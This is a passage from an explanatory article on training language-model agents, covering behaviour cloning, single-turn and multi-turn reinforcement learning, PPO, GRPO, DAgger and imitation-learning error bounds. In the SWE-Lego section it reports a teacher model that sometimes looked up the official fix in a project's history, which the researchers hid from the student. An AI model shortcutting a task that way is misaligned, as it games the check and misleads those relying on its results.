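# Single-turn and multi-turn reinforcement learning for language models, and the limits of training on expert demonstrations

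## Background: decisions in sequence and the ways to train for them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by sampling a token from these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Developers first train the network to predict text, most of it from the web, and then train it further to make it useful. For a long time, "useful" mostly meant giving one good answer to one prompt. The same models now also work as agents that search the web, repair programs and negotiate with people, and each action changes the situation they face next.

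There are three main ways to train a model for this kind of work. The model can copy recorded runs by an expert, learn by trial and error from a numerical score for each response taken alone, or learn the same way from a score for the whole interaction. The last two are forms of reinforcement learning (RL). Researchers disagree about when copying is enough, how much a score for the whole interaction adds, and whether it is safe to optimise for that score.

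### From a prompt to a chain of decisions

An agent is a language model that acts in a loop with an environment, such as a game. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the loop with TextWorld, a text adventure game. A program puts the task and a description of the scene into the model's prompt. The model writes a command such as "go south". The game executes it and returns new text ("You are in front of a garden"), the program adds that text to the prompt, and the model writes another command. This continues until the model finishes the quest or runs out of steps. The paper's basic game has two rooms, three objects and a quest that takes four steps. A shopping or programming agent runs in the same loop, with a website or a code repository in place of the game. Many models write out some reasoning before each command.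 *SAPO* (2026) describes a format in which only the command goes to the environment.

The usual mathematical description of such a loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has these parts:

- The state $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$.
- The action $a_t$ is what the model does there, which for a language model means the text it writes.
- The policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights.
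- The transition probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ describes how the environment responds.
- The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is a number that scores the step. In many agent tasks it is zero until the end: *AgentGym-RL* (2025) has a single outcome reward between 0 and 1 after the last turn.
- The horizon $H$ is the number of decisions in the task.

A trajectory, written $\tau$, is the full record of one attempt, with all its states, actions and rewards.

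"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A description of one room does not meet that condition, because it leaves out what the model found in the other rooms. Most agent tasks are partially observable, meaning that the model receives an observation rather than the full state of the world. *LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a set of test tasks for this kind of training, handles this in the usual way, by treating the whole history of the interaction as the state. Even the whole history leaves some facts hidden. For example, a model that plays a car dealer has to infer from the conversation whether the buyer is growing impatient.

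With these parts in place one can write down how likely a given trajectory is, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, does:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\rho_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The policy appears in the product once for every step, so changing how the model acts on the first turn changes which states it reaches on the fifth. Much of the argument about training methods stems from this dependence.

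### Tokens and turns

One decision could be a whole turn or a single token, and it is not obvious which it should be. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web-shopping agent that writes "search[queen-sized bed, black]". At the turn level, this is one action, and the search engine's response produces the next state. At the token level, "search", "[" and "queen" are separate actions, and each new state is the old text plus one token. ArCHer nests the token-level process inside the turn-level one.

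An agent that takes ten turns of 200 tokens each makes ten decisions if each turn counts as an action, and 2,000 if each token does. Token-level methods then have to propagate a reward at the end back through all 2,000 decisions. Zhou and colleagues report that one such method took more than ten days to converge on a task where a simple imitation method took less than one. Treating each turn as an action shortens the horizon, but an action can then be any string the model could write, and no algorithm can search through all of those.

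A model that writes a long proof makes thousands of token-level decisions, but the task is still single-turn because the model receives no reply along the way. Wang and Ammanabrolu complain that some papers use "multi-turn" loosely, applying it to a single question with a few tool calls in the middle. For agents, the natural unit is a full round of observation, model action and environment update, which *Agent-R1* (2025) treats as one step. Within each step, training still adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. The training software masks out the environment's text so that the model learns only from tokens it wrote.

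### Three objectives

Behaviour cloning trains the model to predict the expert's next action:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}_E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big]$$

Single-turn RL maximises the expected score of one response to one prompt:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\ y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

Multi-turn RL maximises the expected total reward of a whole trajectory:

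$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, and the subscript tells what the average runs over.

Behaviour cloning trains a model to maximise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's actions in $\mathcal{D}_E$, a collection of states that an expert met, each paired with the action the expert took. The logarithm is zero when the model gives the expert's action a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. The objective contains no reward. For language models, the method is called supervised fine-tuning, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the two objectives are the same. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) also describes the first stage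 of training, on web text, as behaviour cloning.

In single-turn RL, $x$ is a prompt from a fixed collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a response that the model writes during training, and $r(x,y)$ is its score. The score may come from a second network trained to predict human preferences, or from a check such as comparing a final answer with the right one. An early and influential example is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT and used about 31,000 prompts in the RL stage. The paper describes a "bandit environment", named after the one-armed bandit, in which the model receives a random customer prompt and responds, and the episode ends with a reward. As Lambert points out, the response has no influence on which prompt comes next. A prompt can contain earlier turns of a conversation, but those turns existed before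 training began.

In multi-turn RL the average is over trajectories that the current policy generates with the environment, with the probabilities $p_\theta(\tau)$ given above. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. A reward ten turns away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight at $\gamma = 0.9$ and all of it at $\gamma = 1$. Lambert notes that training on human preferences almost always sets $\gamma$ to 1, because the reward judges the response as a whole. He expects discounting to matter again for agents, whose steps are separate decisions with separate consequences. Zhang and colleagues treat single-turn RL as the degenerate case of the same process, in which $H = 1$, the starting state is $x$ and the only action is $y$. The third objective then becomes the second.

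Both kinds of RL often add a penalty if the model drifts too far from where it started. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions.

| Method | Source of the situations | Source of the actions | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | The expert's trajectories | The expert | Probability given to the expert's action |
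| Single-turn RL | A fixed set of prompts | The model | Reward for one response |
| Multi-turn RL | The model's earlier actions and the environment's replies | The model | Reward for the whole interaction |

The last row is the only one in which the model's own actions decide which situations it trains on. Suppose a programming agent often edits the wrong file. In behaviour cloning, the state after this mistake appears in the data only if the expert made the same mistake. In single-turn RL, it appears only if somebody put it in the prompt set. In multi-turn RL, it appears whenever the model makes the mistake, and the reward for the run depends partly on how well the model recovers.

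Many developers train search agents on one reward for the final answer and treat the whole run as one long response. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, class this borderline case as a single-turn formulation of a multi-turn task. The objective is still the third one, since the model's own queries determine which search results it has to work with, but the training does not divide credit between turns.

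### Copying only the successes

Filtered behaviour cloning is a simple way to use rewards in imitation learning. The method is to collect trajectories from the model or another source, score them, keep only the best, and train on those with the ordinary behaviour-cloning objective. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a study of robot control, used it as a baseline, running the robot policy 30 times on a task and then fine-tuning it on its successful runs. The version for mathematics problems in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) is called rejection sampling fine-tuning and keeps the sampled solutions whose answers are correct.

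*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a slightly more general form, which weights each trajectory with a positive reward by that reward and ignores the rest. If all the positive rewards equal 1 and the data do not depend on the model, this is plain supervised fine-tuning. Because the reward applies to whole trajectories, training includes the bad steps in successful runs and leaves out the good steps in failed ones.

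Filtering also shrinks the dataset. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which studied learning the strategy game StarCraft II from recorded matches, found that having fewer episodes hurt generalisation. Behaviour cloning on the whole dataset, followed by fine-tuning on top-tier games at a lower learning rate, generalised better than training on either set alone.

### Values, advantages and the policy gradient

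When the only reward comes at the end of a run, an RL algorithm needs some estimate of how promising things look in the middle. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onward if the policy $\pi$ carries on from there. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the model first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. The difference between them is the advantage:

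$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Suppose an agent fixing a program can either read the error log or start editing at once, and does each half the time. It succeeds in 60 per cent of runs when it reads the log first and 20 per cent when it edits at once, and success earns a reward of 1. With no discounting, the two Q-values are 0.6 and 0.2, and the value of the state is their average, 0.4. The advantages are therefore +0.2 and −0.2, even though neither action earns an immediate reward.

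Policy-gradient methods use these numbers to change the weights. Write $J(\theta)$ for the expected total reward, with $\gamma = 1$ to keep things simple. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} A^{\pi_\theta}(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The advantage sets the size of the move, and a negative advantage reverses it. The formula contains no description of the environment because the logarithm turns the product for $p_\theta(\tau)$ into a sum, and the terms for the starting state and the transitions do not contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero. The gradient can therefore be estimated by running the environment, without knowing its rules. Replacing the advantage with the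 total reward of the trajectory gives the same gradient on average, but with much more noise.

Behaviour cloning has nearly the same gradient as policy-gradient methods. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) writes the two in one notation, where they differ only in where the data come from and what multiplies the gradient of the log-probability. In behaviour cloning the multiplier is always 1, so training pushes up the log-probability of every recorded action with the same weight, and the data cannot mark an action as one the model should take less often.

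Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, deals with a practical difficulty. Fresh trajectories are expensive, so one would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, but the policy can then change so much that it collapses. PPO tracks a ratio $\rho_t$, the action's probability now divided by its probability when the batch was new, and maximises the average of

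$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action that had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.12. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 without it. The advantages come from a learned value function, which for a language model usually means training a second network of about the same size.

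Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced, does without the second network. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

If one answer in four is right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64. When all the answers are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the model learns nothing from the question. On an agent task, the group consists of whole trajectories, and every turn in a trajectory receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped.

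### Where the data come from

Online training collects new trajectories as it goes, while offline training works from a fixed dataset. Data are on-policy if the current version of the model generated them and off-policy if they came from anything else, including an earlier version of the model. Online training can still use off-policy data. ArCHer is online because it keeps interacting with the environment, but it trains its value function on everything it has collected so far, most of which is off-policy. Lambert observes that PPO and GRPO are on-policy in theory but slightly off-policy in practice, because large training systems keep generating text while the weights are changing. Single-turn RL is also usually online, because the model generates new responses to a fixed set of prompts.

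Sampling fresh data from the current model can help even when the algorithm only imitates that data. DeepSeekMath used a model of 1.3 billion parameters, small even in 2024, to compare fine-tuning on correct answers sampled once from the initial model with fine-tuning on correct answers sampled continually from the model in training. The two did about equally well at first. Later the continual version did clearly better, presumably because the model had by then diverged from the initial model that produced the fixed set. However, fresh data requires interaction, which is slow and expensive when the environment is a live website or a person.

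The word "sub-optimal" has two meanings in this literature. Abdulhai and colleagues apply it to data, meaning trajectories that contain mistakes or fail. Wei and colleagues apply it to results when they write that GRPO's uniform advantages lead to sub-optimal performance on long tasks. In this second sense, a training method is sub-optimal if another method would have produced a policy with higher expected reward. Neither kind of sub-optimality implies the other. Flawless demonstrations can produce a poor policy if there are too few of them, and flawed runs can together contain all the parts of a good one. For example, one run might reach the middle of a maze quickly and then get lost, while another wanders to the same spot and then goes straight to the exit. Joining the two good halves, which Abdulhai and colleagues call trajectory stitching, gives a perfect run that appears nowhere in the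 data.

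## The case for training on expert demonstrations

Most language agents learn from demonstrations, usually for practical reasons. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) would rather have agents learn from their own attempts, but in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* they describe fine-tuning on expert data as the workaround most developers settle for, because many environments return no usable reward. For example, after an agent submits a web form, the page may appear to accept it without showing whether each field was right. To use RL here, a developer has to write a program that inspects the result or train a second model to judge it, whereas behaviour cloning requires only a recording of somebody filling in the form correctly.

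The recording also provides a training signal at every token. A run of ten turns with 200 tokens each gives the model 2,000 expert choices to predict, whereas an RL run of the same length may yield a single reward of 0 or 1.

Training on demonstrations is also stable and cheap, since it works the same way as pre-training. RL on programming tasks needs a working copy of the software for every attempt, and tasks that come with one are scarce. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds that RL takes more computation and that training easily collapses when its settings are slightly off. In *SERA* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI spent a total of $2,000 on generating data and fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter coding agent. It estimates that its method matches SkyRL, an agent trained with RL, at one twenty-sixth of the cost, though the estimate relies on scaling laws that it fitted itself.

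Demonstrations also help a weak model get started. RL can reinforce only what the model already does some of the time. If a model solves a task once in a thousand attempts and trains with GRPO in groups of 64, about 94 per cent of the groups will contain no success and so provide no learning signal. Behaviour cloning works even if the model never succeeds on its own. Its gradient is largest for expert actions to which the model assigns a low probability, and shrinks as that probability approaches 1. Many developers therefore begin with demonstrations even when they intend to continue with RL.

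### What a small set of good trajectories can do

*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion parameters, on 78 trajectories, one per task. Sixty of the tasks came from the work of developers and researchers, and the other 18 came from code changes in popular GitHub repositories. Four doctoral students worked through the tasks with GPT-5, repeating each one until it succeeded. The trajectories average 42,400 tokens, so although the set has few tasks, it contains about 3.3 million tokens.

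The main test was AgencyBench, which has ten long assignments, such as building a chat system in C++ or finding datasets that meet a list of conditions. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same model on three larger datasets that other developers had made for training agents.

| Training data added to GLM-4.5 | Samples | AgencyBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1 |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5 |
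| CC-Bench trajectories | 260 | 29.2 |
| AFM web-agent data | 7,610 | 36.7 |
| AFM code-agent data | 10,000 | 47.8 |

Two of the larger datasets made the model worse. The paper's headline improvement of 53.7 per cent over training on 10,000 samples is relative. The absolute difference is 25.7 points, which is still very large.

It is less clear how far the result generalises. There are only ten assignments, and the sample query printed in the paper, a Gomoku board game built in five stages, closely resembles one of them. On the seven other benchmarks that Xiao and colleagues ran with the same command-line tools, the unweighted average rises only from 42.1 to 45.6. Without those tools, the reported average rises from 48.7 to 50.0. Training on the 78 trajectories seems to have taught the model to carry out long jobs of a particular kind with a particular set of tools, and to have improved its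 general ability much less. That may be enough for a developer who wants an agent for exactly such jobs.

SWE-Lego gives broader evidence, with more data and a harder test. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) describes the test, SWE-bench Verified, as 500 real issues from Python projects, selected by people for quality. Tao and colleagues had a 480-billion-parameter model attempt about 32,000 repair tasks, kept about 18,000 of its trajectories, and fine-tuned much smaller models on them. Qwen3-32B went from resolving 23.2 per cent of the issues to 52.6 per cent, and an 8-billion-parameter model reached 42.2 per cent. Of Qwen3-32B's 29.4-point gain, 25.6 points came from the data and 3.8 from refinements to the training.

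In one of these refinements, the team kept successful runs that contained errors but left the tokens of any command that produced an error out of the loss. The student would then not learn to repeat the mistake, but could still learn the correction that followed. The team also kept about 4,000 runs in which the teacher found the right file but failed to fix it, and these added 1.2 points. The teacher sometimes looked up the official fix in the project's version history, so the team hid that history to keep the student from learning to do the same.

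These methods still use some reward signal. Tao and colleagues ran each project's tests to decide which trajectories to keep, and only about 30 per cent of the teacher's attempts passed in a sample of 100 tasks. For LIMI, doctoral students made the same kind of selection by hand. In both cases, though, the runs were judged only once, before training began, and the student never had to produce a successful run itself.

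Later work suggests that selecting demonstrations more carefully can improve results further. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the known fix for each issue to work out what a programmer must find out first, and curates the teacher's runs accordingly, without showing the student the fix. Fine-tuning on 1,800 of these trajectories scored up to 10.8 points higher than fine-tuning on runs chosen only for passing the tests. In the comparison in *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, the best agent trained by fine-tuning alone as of April 2026 had 32 billion parameters and resolved 62.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified.

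Robotics researchers have had similar experiences. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that training on human demonstrations solved tasks that the RL methods in the comparison could not. It concludes that when imitation fails, researchers should examine the coverage of the data, the training choices and the change in conditions between training and use, rather than blame supervised learning itself, as the classic theoretical objection does.

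### Why small errors might compound

A model that imitates an expert almost perfectly on the expert's own trajectories may still do badly when it acts alone, because a small error can take it to a situation the expert never showed it. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on how much worse than the expert such a model can do, and the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

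Suppose that each of the $H$ steps in a task costs between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the clone chooses a different action from the expert at step $t$, in the states that the expert visits, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of $\epsilon_t$ over all steps. Until its first mistake, the clone passes through the same states as the expert would. The probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$. After that the training data give no assurance of anything, so in the worst case the clone pays the full cost of 1 at every step that remains, including this one. Summing over the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives

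$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\epsilon_t \;=\; \epsilon H^2$$

The bound contains $H$ twice because there are $H$ chances to make a mistake and a single mistake can spoil up to $H$ steps. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 10, whereas mistakes that spoiled only their own step would lose 0.1 on average. At an error rate of one in a hundred, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because it equals the worst possible result. If the whole task is worth at most $R$, whatever its length, each first mistake can lose up to $R$, and the same argument gives $RH\epsilon$.

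*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the worst case can occur, citing an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training the learner sees the correct previous item, but in use it sees its own prediction, so after one error its predictions stay wrong until a second error cancels the first. For 100 items and a training error rate of one in a thousand, the paper's formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times the 0.1 expected from the training error rate alone.

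### Asking the expert about the learner's own states

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It changes which situations the expert labels:

1. Train a policy on the expert's trajectories.
2. Run this policy and record the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Train a new policy on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.

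After several rounds, the developer keeps the policy that does best in validation. The expert can also take some of the actions during the early rounds, to avoid labelling states that only a very poor policy would reach. If a programming agent edits the wrong file, the expert says to undo the edit, and the next policy trains on that answer. This method doesn't need a reward function, but the expert has to stay available to answer questions.

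The guarantee for DAgger comes from comparing policies in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert acts for the rest. Moving the handover one step later gives the learner one more decision, which differs from the expert's with probability $\epsilon$ on average, now measured on the states that the learner itself reaches. If the expert takes over straight afterwards, one wrong action lowers the expected return by at most $\mu$. Replacing the expert with the learner for all $H$ steps therefore lowers the expected return by at most $\mu H\epsilon$.

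The quantity $\mu$ is the recoverability parameter. In terms of the expert's value functions, it is the smallest number for which

$$V^{\pi_E}(s) - Q^{\pi_E}(s,a) \le \mu$$

in every state and for every action, where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. In other words, no action has an advantage below $-\mu$ when the expert is there to repair the damage. Opening an irrelevant file wastes a turn, so $\mu$ is small. Sending money to the wrong account may ruin the whole task, in which case $\mu = R$ and the bound is no better in form than the one for plain cloning. DAgger therefore helps most when mistakes are easy to undo. It outperformed earlier imitation methods in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a person was the expert, and in Super Mario Bros., where a near-optimal planning program was.

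Consulting an expert throughout training can be expensive. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* describes a cheaper way to show the model what happens when it departs from the expert's actions. At each state in the demonstrations, the agent tries several other actions and records what the environment returns, such as an error message for an invalid date. It then trains on the demonstrations and also learns either to predict these results or to explain why the expert's action was better. Across eight environments, this beat plain imitation and gave comparable or better results with half the expert data or less. An agent can evidently learn some of what demonstrations leave out without a reward or further help from the expert.

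### Removing the horizon from the bound

For over a decade, researchers took the extra factor of $H$ to be the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that, under fairly standard assumptions, the factor comes from the old analysis and not from behaviour cloning. They considered an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies that includes the expert's, $n$ expert trajectories, and a total reward between 0 and $R$. The learner uses ordinary behaviour cloning, which picks the candidate with the lowest logarithmic loss. Regret here means the expected total reward of the expert minus that of the learner. Leaving out constants and a term for the level of confidence, the two bounds are

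$$\text{old: } \frac{RH\log|\Pi|}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{new: } \frac{R\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

For a task with 100 turns and a reward of 1 for success ($H = 100$, $R = 1$), the old bound is $100\log|\Pi|/n$ and the new one is $\log|\Pi|/n$. With about 485 million candidate policies, $\log|\Pi|$ is 20. Guaranteeing a gap in success rate of at most 5 percentage points then takes 40,000 demonstrations under the old bound and 400 under the new one. With 1,000 turns, the old figure would rise to 400,000 and the new one would stay at 400.

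The factor disappears when one compares whole trajectories and not single steps. For a candidate $\pi$, let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the probability that it departs from the expert at least once in a run:

$$\Delta(\pi) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

The product is the probability that $\pi$ repeats all the expert's actions in $\tau$. A run without a departure earns as much reward as the expert's, and a departure lowers the total reward by at most $R$, however early it comes. So the regret is at most $R\,\Delta(\pi)$, with no factor of $H$.

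It remains to show that training makes $\Delta$ small. The log loss on a trajectory is the sum of the losses at its steps, which equals minus the logarithm of the product above. Minimising it therefore fits whole trajectories, even though the software works token by token. The expert's own policy is among the candidates and has a loss of zero, so the winner must also have a loss of zero, which means that it reproduces every demonstration with certainty. Now take a bad candidate, one with $\Delta$ above some threshold $x$. It can reproduce a random demonstration with certainty at most a fraction $1-x$ of the time. It survives $n$ independent demonstrations with probability at most $(1-x)^n$, which is no more than $e^{-nx}$. The probability that any bad candidate survives is at most $|\Pi|e^{-nx}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $x$ gives, with probability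 at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{R\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that training selects and $J$ is expected total reward.

The older analysis used the average error per step, $\epsilon$. It first bounded $\epsilon$ by $\Delta$, which is exact only if a policy that errs in a trajectory errs at every step of it. It then multiplied by $H$ to get back to whole trajectories, which is exact only if the policy errs just once. No policy meets both conditions when $H$ is greater than 1. The theorem of Ross and Bagnell remains true for a given $\epsilon$, but a trajectory of 100 steps contains 100 examples to learn from, so $\epsilon$ can be correspondingly smaller.

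The proof above covers only the simplest case. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) attributes the general result to a finer analysis using the Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It also states the bounds for tasks that give a reward at every step, where $R$ grows in proportion to $H$ and the bound improves from $H^2$ to $H$. The bound is independent of the horizon only when the total reward is also independent of it, as in the many agent tasks that give a single reward for the outcome.

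Foster, Block and Misra also tested the prediction by cloning trained experts in Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, and in an Atari game, using episodes of different lengths. The gap between clone and expert, relative to the available reward, did not widen as the episodes got longer. The experiments used small control policies, not language models, so they support the mathematics but do not settle whether the prediction holds for language model agents.

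### Whether access to the expert still helps

The same work includes a lower bound on the number of expert trajectories needed. By this measure, no method can improve on behaviour cloning in general, even if it can query the expert as it learns.

A small example shows why. Suppose that a task opens in an unusual situation in one run out of $n$, with two possible actions, and that the wrong one loses the whole reward $R$. There is about a 37 per cent chance that none of $n$ demonstrations includes this opening. The learner then has to guess and is wrong half the time, so its expected regret is about $0.18R/n$. DAgger is equally likely to miss the opening, because neither the learner nor the expert can choose how a run begins. A method can do better only under a further assumption about the task, or if methods are compared by a different measure.

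*Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (Li and Zhang, 2024) measures the expert's work in labelled states, because labelling a whole trajectory of 1,000 states takes far more work than labelling one. Its variant of DAgger runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert about that state and updates at once. After $N$ such questions, its regret is at most about $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$. If an interactive answer takes $C$ times as much effort as one recorded step, the same total effort yields $CN/H$ full demonstrations, and cloning them gives a bound of $RH\log|\Pi|/(CN)$. Asking questions is therefore the better use of effort when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. For a task worth 1 ($R = 1$) in which no mistake loses more than 0.05 if the expert then takes over ($\mu = 0.05$), the advantage disappears when an interactive answer takes about 20 times as much effort as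 a recorded step.

Li and Zhang tested this on four simulated robots with episodes of 1,000 steps. On several of them, their method matched or beat behaviour cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. A hybrid that starts from recorded demonstrations and then queries the expert did better than either source alone in some environments and at some label prices. Interaction with an expert can therefore still be worthwhile, but the case for it now depends on the price of each label and how easy it is to recover from mistakes, and no longer on an unavoidable penalty on long tasks.

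### What the theorem assumes

The horizon-free bound depends on several conditions:

- **A deterministic expert.** The expert takes the same action whenever it is in the same state. For experts that vary, the general guarantee improves more slowly with $n$.
- **A policy class that contains the expert.** *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) calls this expert realizability and notes that it often fails in practice.
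- **Shared parameters.** The size of the policy class must not grow with the horizon. If every step had its own separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ would be proportional to $H$, and the factor would return. A language model uses the same weights at every turn.
- **Successful training on representative data.** The $n$ trajectories are independent samples of the expert's behaviour on the tasks that the learner will face, and the optimiser finds the candidate with the lowest log loss.
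- **A bounded total reward.** The reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$.

Language models also have an advantage over robots because their actions are discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* notes that log loss breaks down for a deterministic expert with continuous actions, such as the exact force on a joint. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise describes compounding errors as milder in discrete settings.

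Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the learner will perform nearly as well as the expert. If the expert solves 60 per cent of the tasks, a perfect clone also solves 60 per cent, and more demonstrations of the same kind will not raise that figure. The bound measures regret against the expert's reward $J(\pi_E)$, which may be far below the best reward any policy could achieve.

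## The case for rewarding one response at a time

Reinforcement learning can in principle train a model to outperform the expert, and the form that needs the fewest resources scores one response at a time. A developer needs only a prompt and a way to score the answer. The model can write hundreds of answers in parallel because none has to wait for a reply, and each score comes directly after the answer it evaluates.

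In multi-turn training, each turn must wait for the previous one, and something must supply the replies. A conversational agent needs replies from a person, but Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that real users are rarely available during training and realistic simulated users are hard to build. Training on long trajectories is also fragile. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Kimi-Dev* that RL for software agents often becomes unstable or collapses once trajectories exceed a few dozen steps. Some researchers also prefer single-turn training on safety grounds, because it doesn't reward a model for steering later turns.

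Single-turn RL became the default through preference training, in which people or other models compare responses. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) says that this approach, in its early successes, optimised single-turn interactions, as InstructGPT did with random customer prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, was also single-turn. According to *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024), developers who applied such methods to recorded dialogues commonly treated everything before the last turn as one long prompt and trained only the final response. In later RL on mathematics and programming problems, the model likewise gave one answer to each problem and received one score.

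### Cutting a long task into single turns

A recorded run of twenty turns contains twenty prompts, one for each turn, made up of everything before it. A developer can give the model one of these prompts, sample several candidates for the next turn and score them without generating the rest of the run. Whether this trains the model for the whole task depends on how the developer scores the candidates.

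Jiang and colleagues state the condition exactly. Let $\pi$ be the current policy and $Q^\pi(s,a)$, as before, the expected future reward after action $a$. Suppose that single-turn training produces a new policy $\pi'$ with

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi'(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

in every state $s$. Then $\pi'$ earns at least as much as $\pi$ over the whole interaction, from any starting state. To see why, imagine using $\pi'$ for the first turn only and $\pi$ for the rest. By assumption this is at least as good as using $\pi$ throughout. The same holds in whatever state comes next, so using $\pi'$ for two turns is at least as good as using it for one, and so on to the end.

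Splitting a task into single turns loses nothing if each turn is scored by $Q^\pi$, but estimating $Q^\pi$ takes data from whole interactions. Methods that avoid this use a score that is easier to obtain, such as agreement with an expert or the immediate result of the turn. They rely on that score to rank actions in roughly the same order as $Q^\pi$.

### Agreement with an expert as the reward

In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model on the states in expert trajectories. In each state, the model samples a group of actions, and each action earns a reward of 1 if it matches the expert's and 0 otherwise. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the model. The environment does not have to run during training.

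Training with this reward is similar to behaviour cloning. The expected reward in a state is $\pi(a^E \mid s)$, the probability that the model gives to the expert's action $a^E$, and cloning maximises the logarithm of this probability. Both objectives reach their maximum when the model always takes the expert's action.

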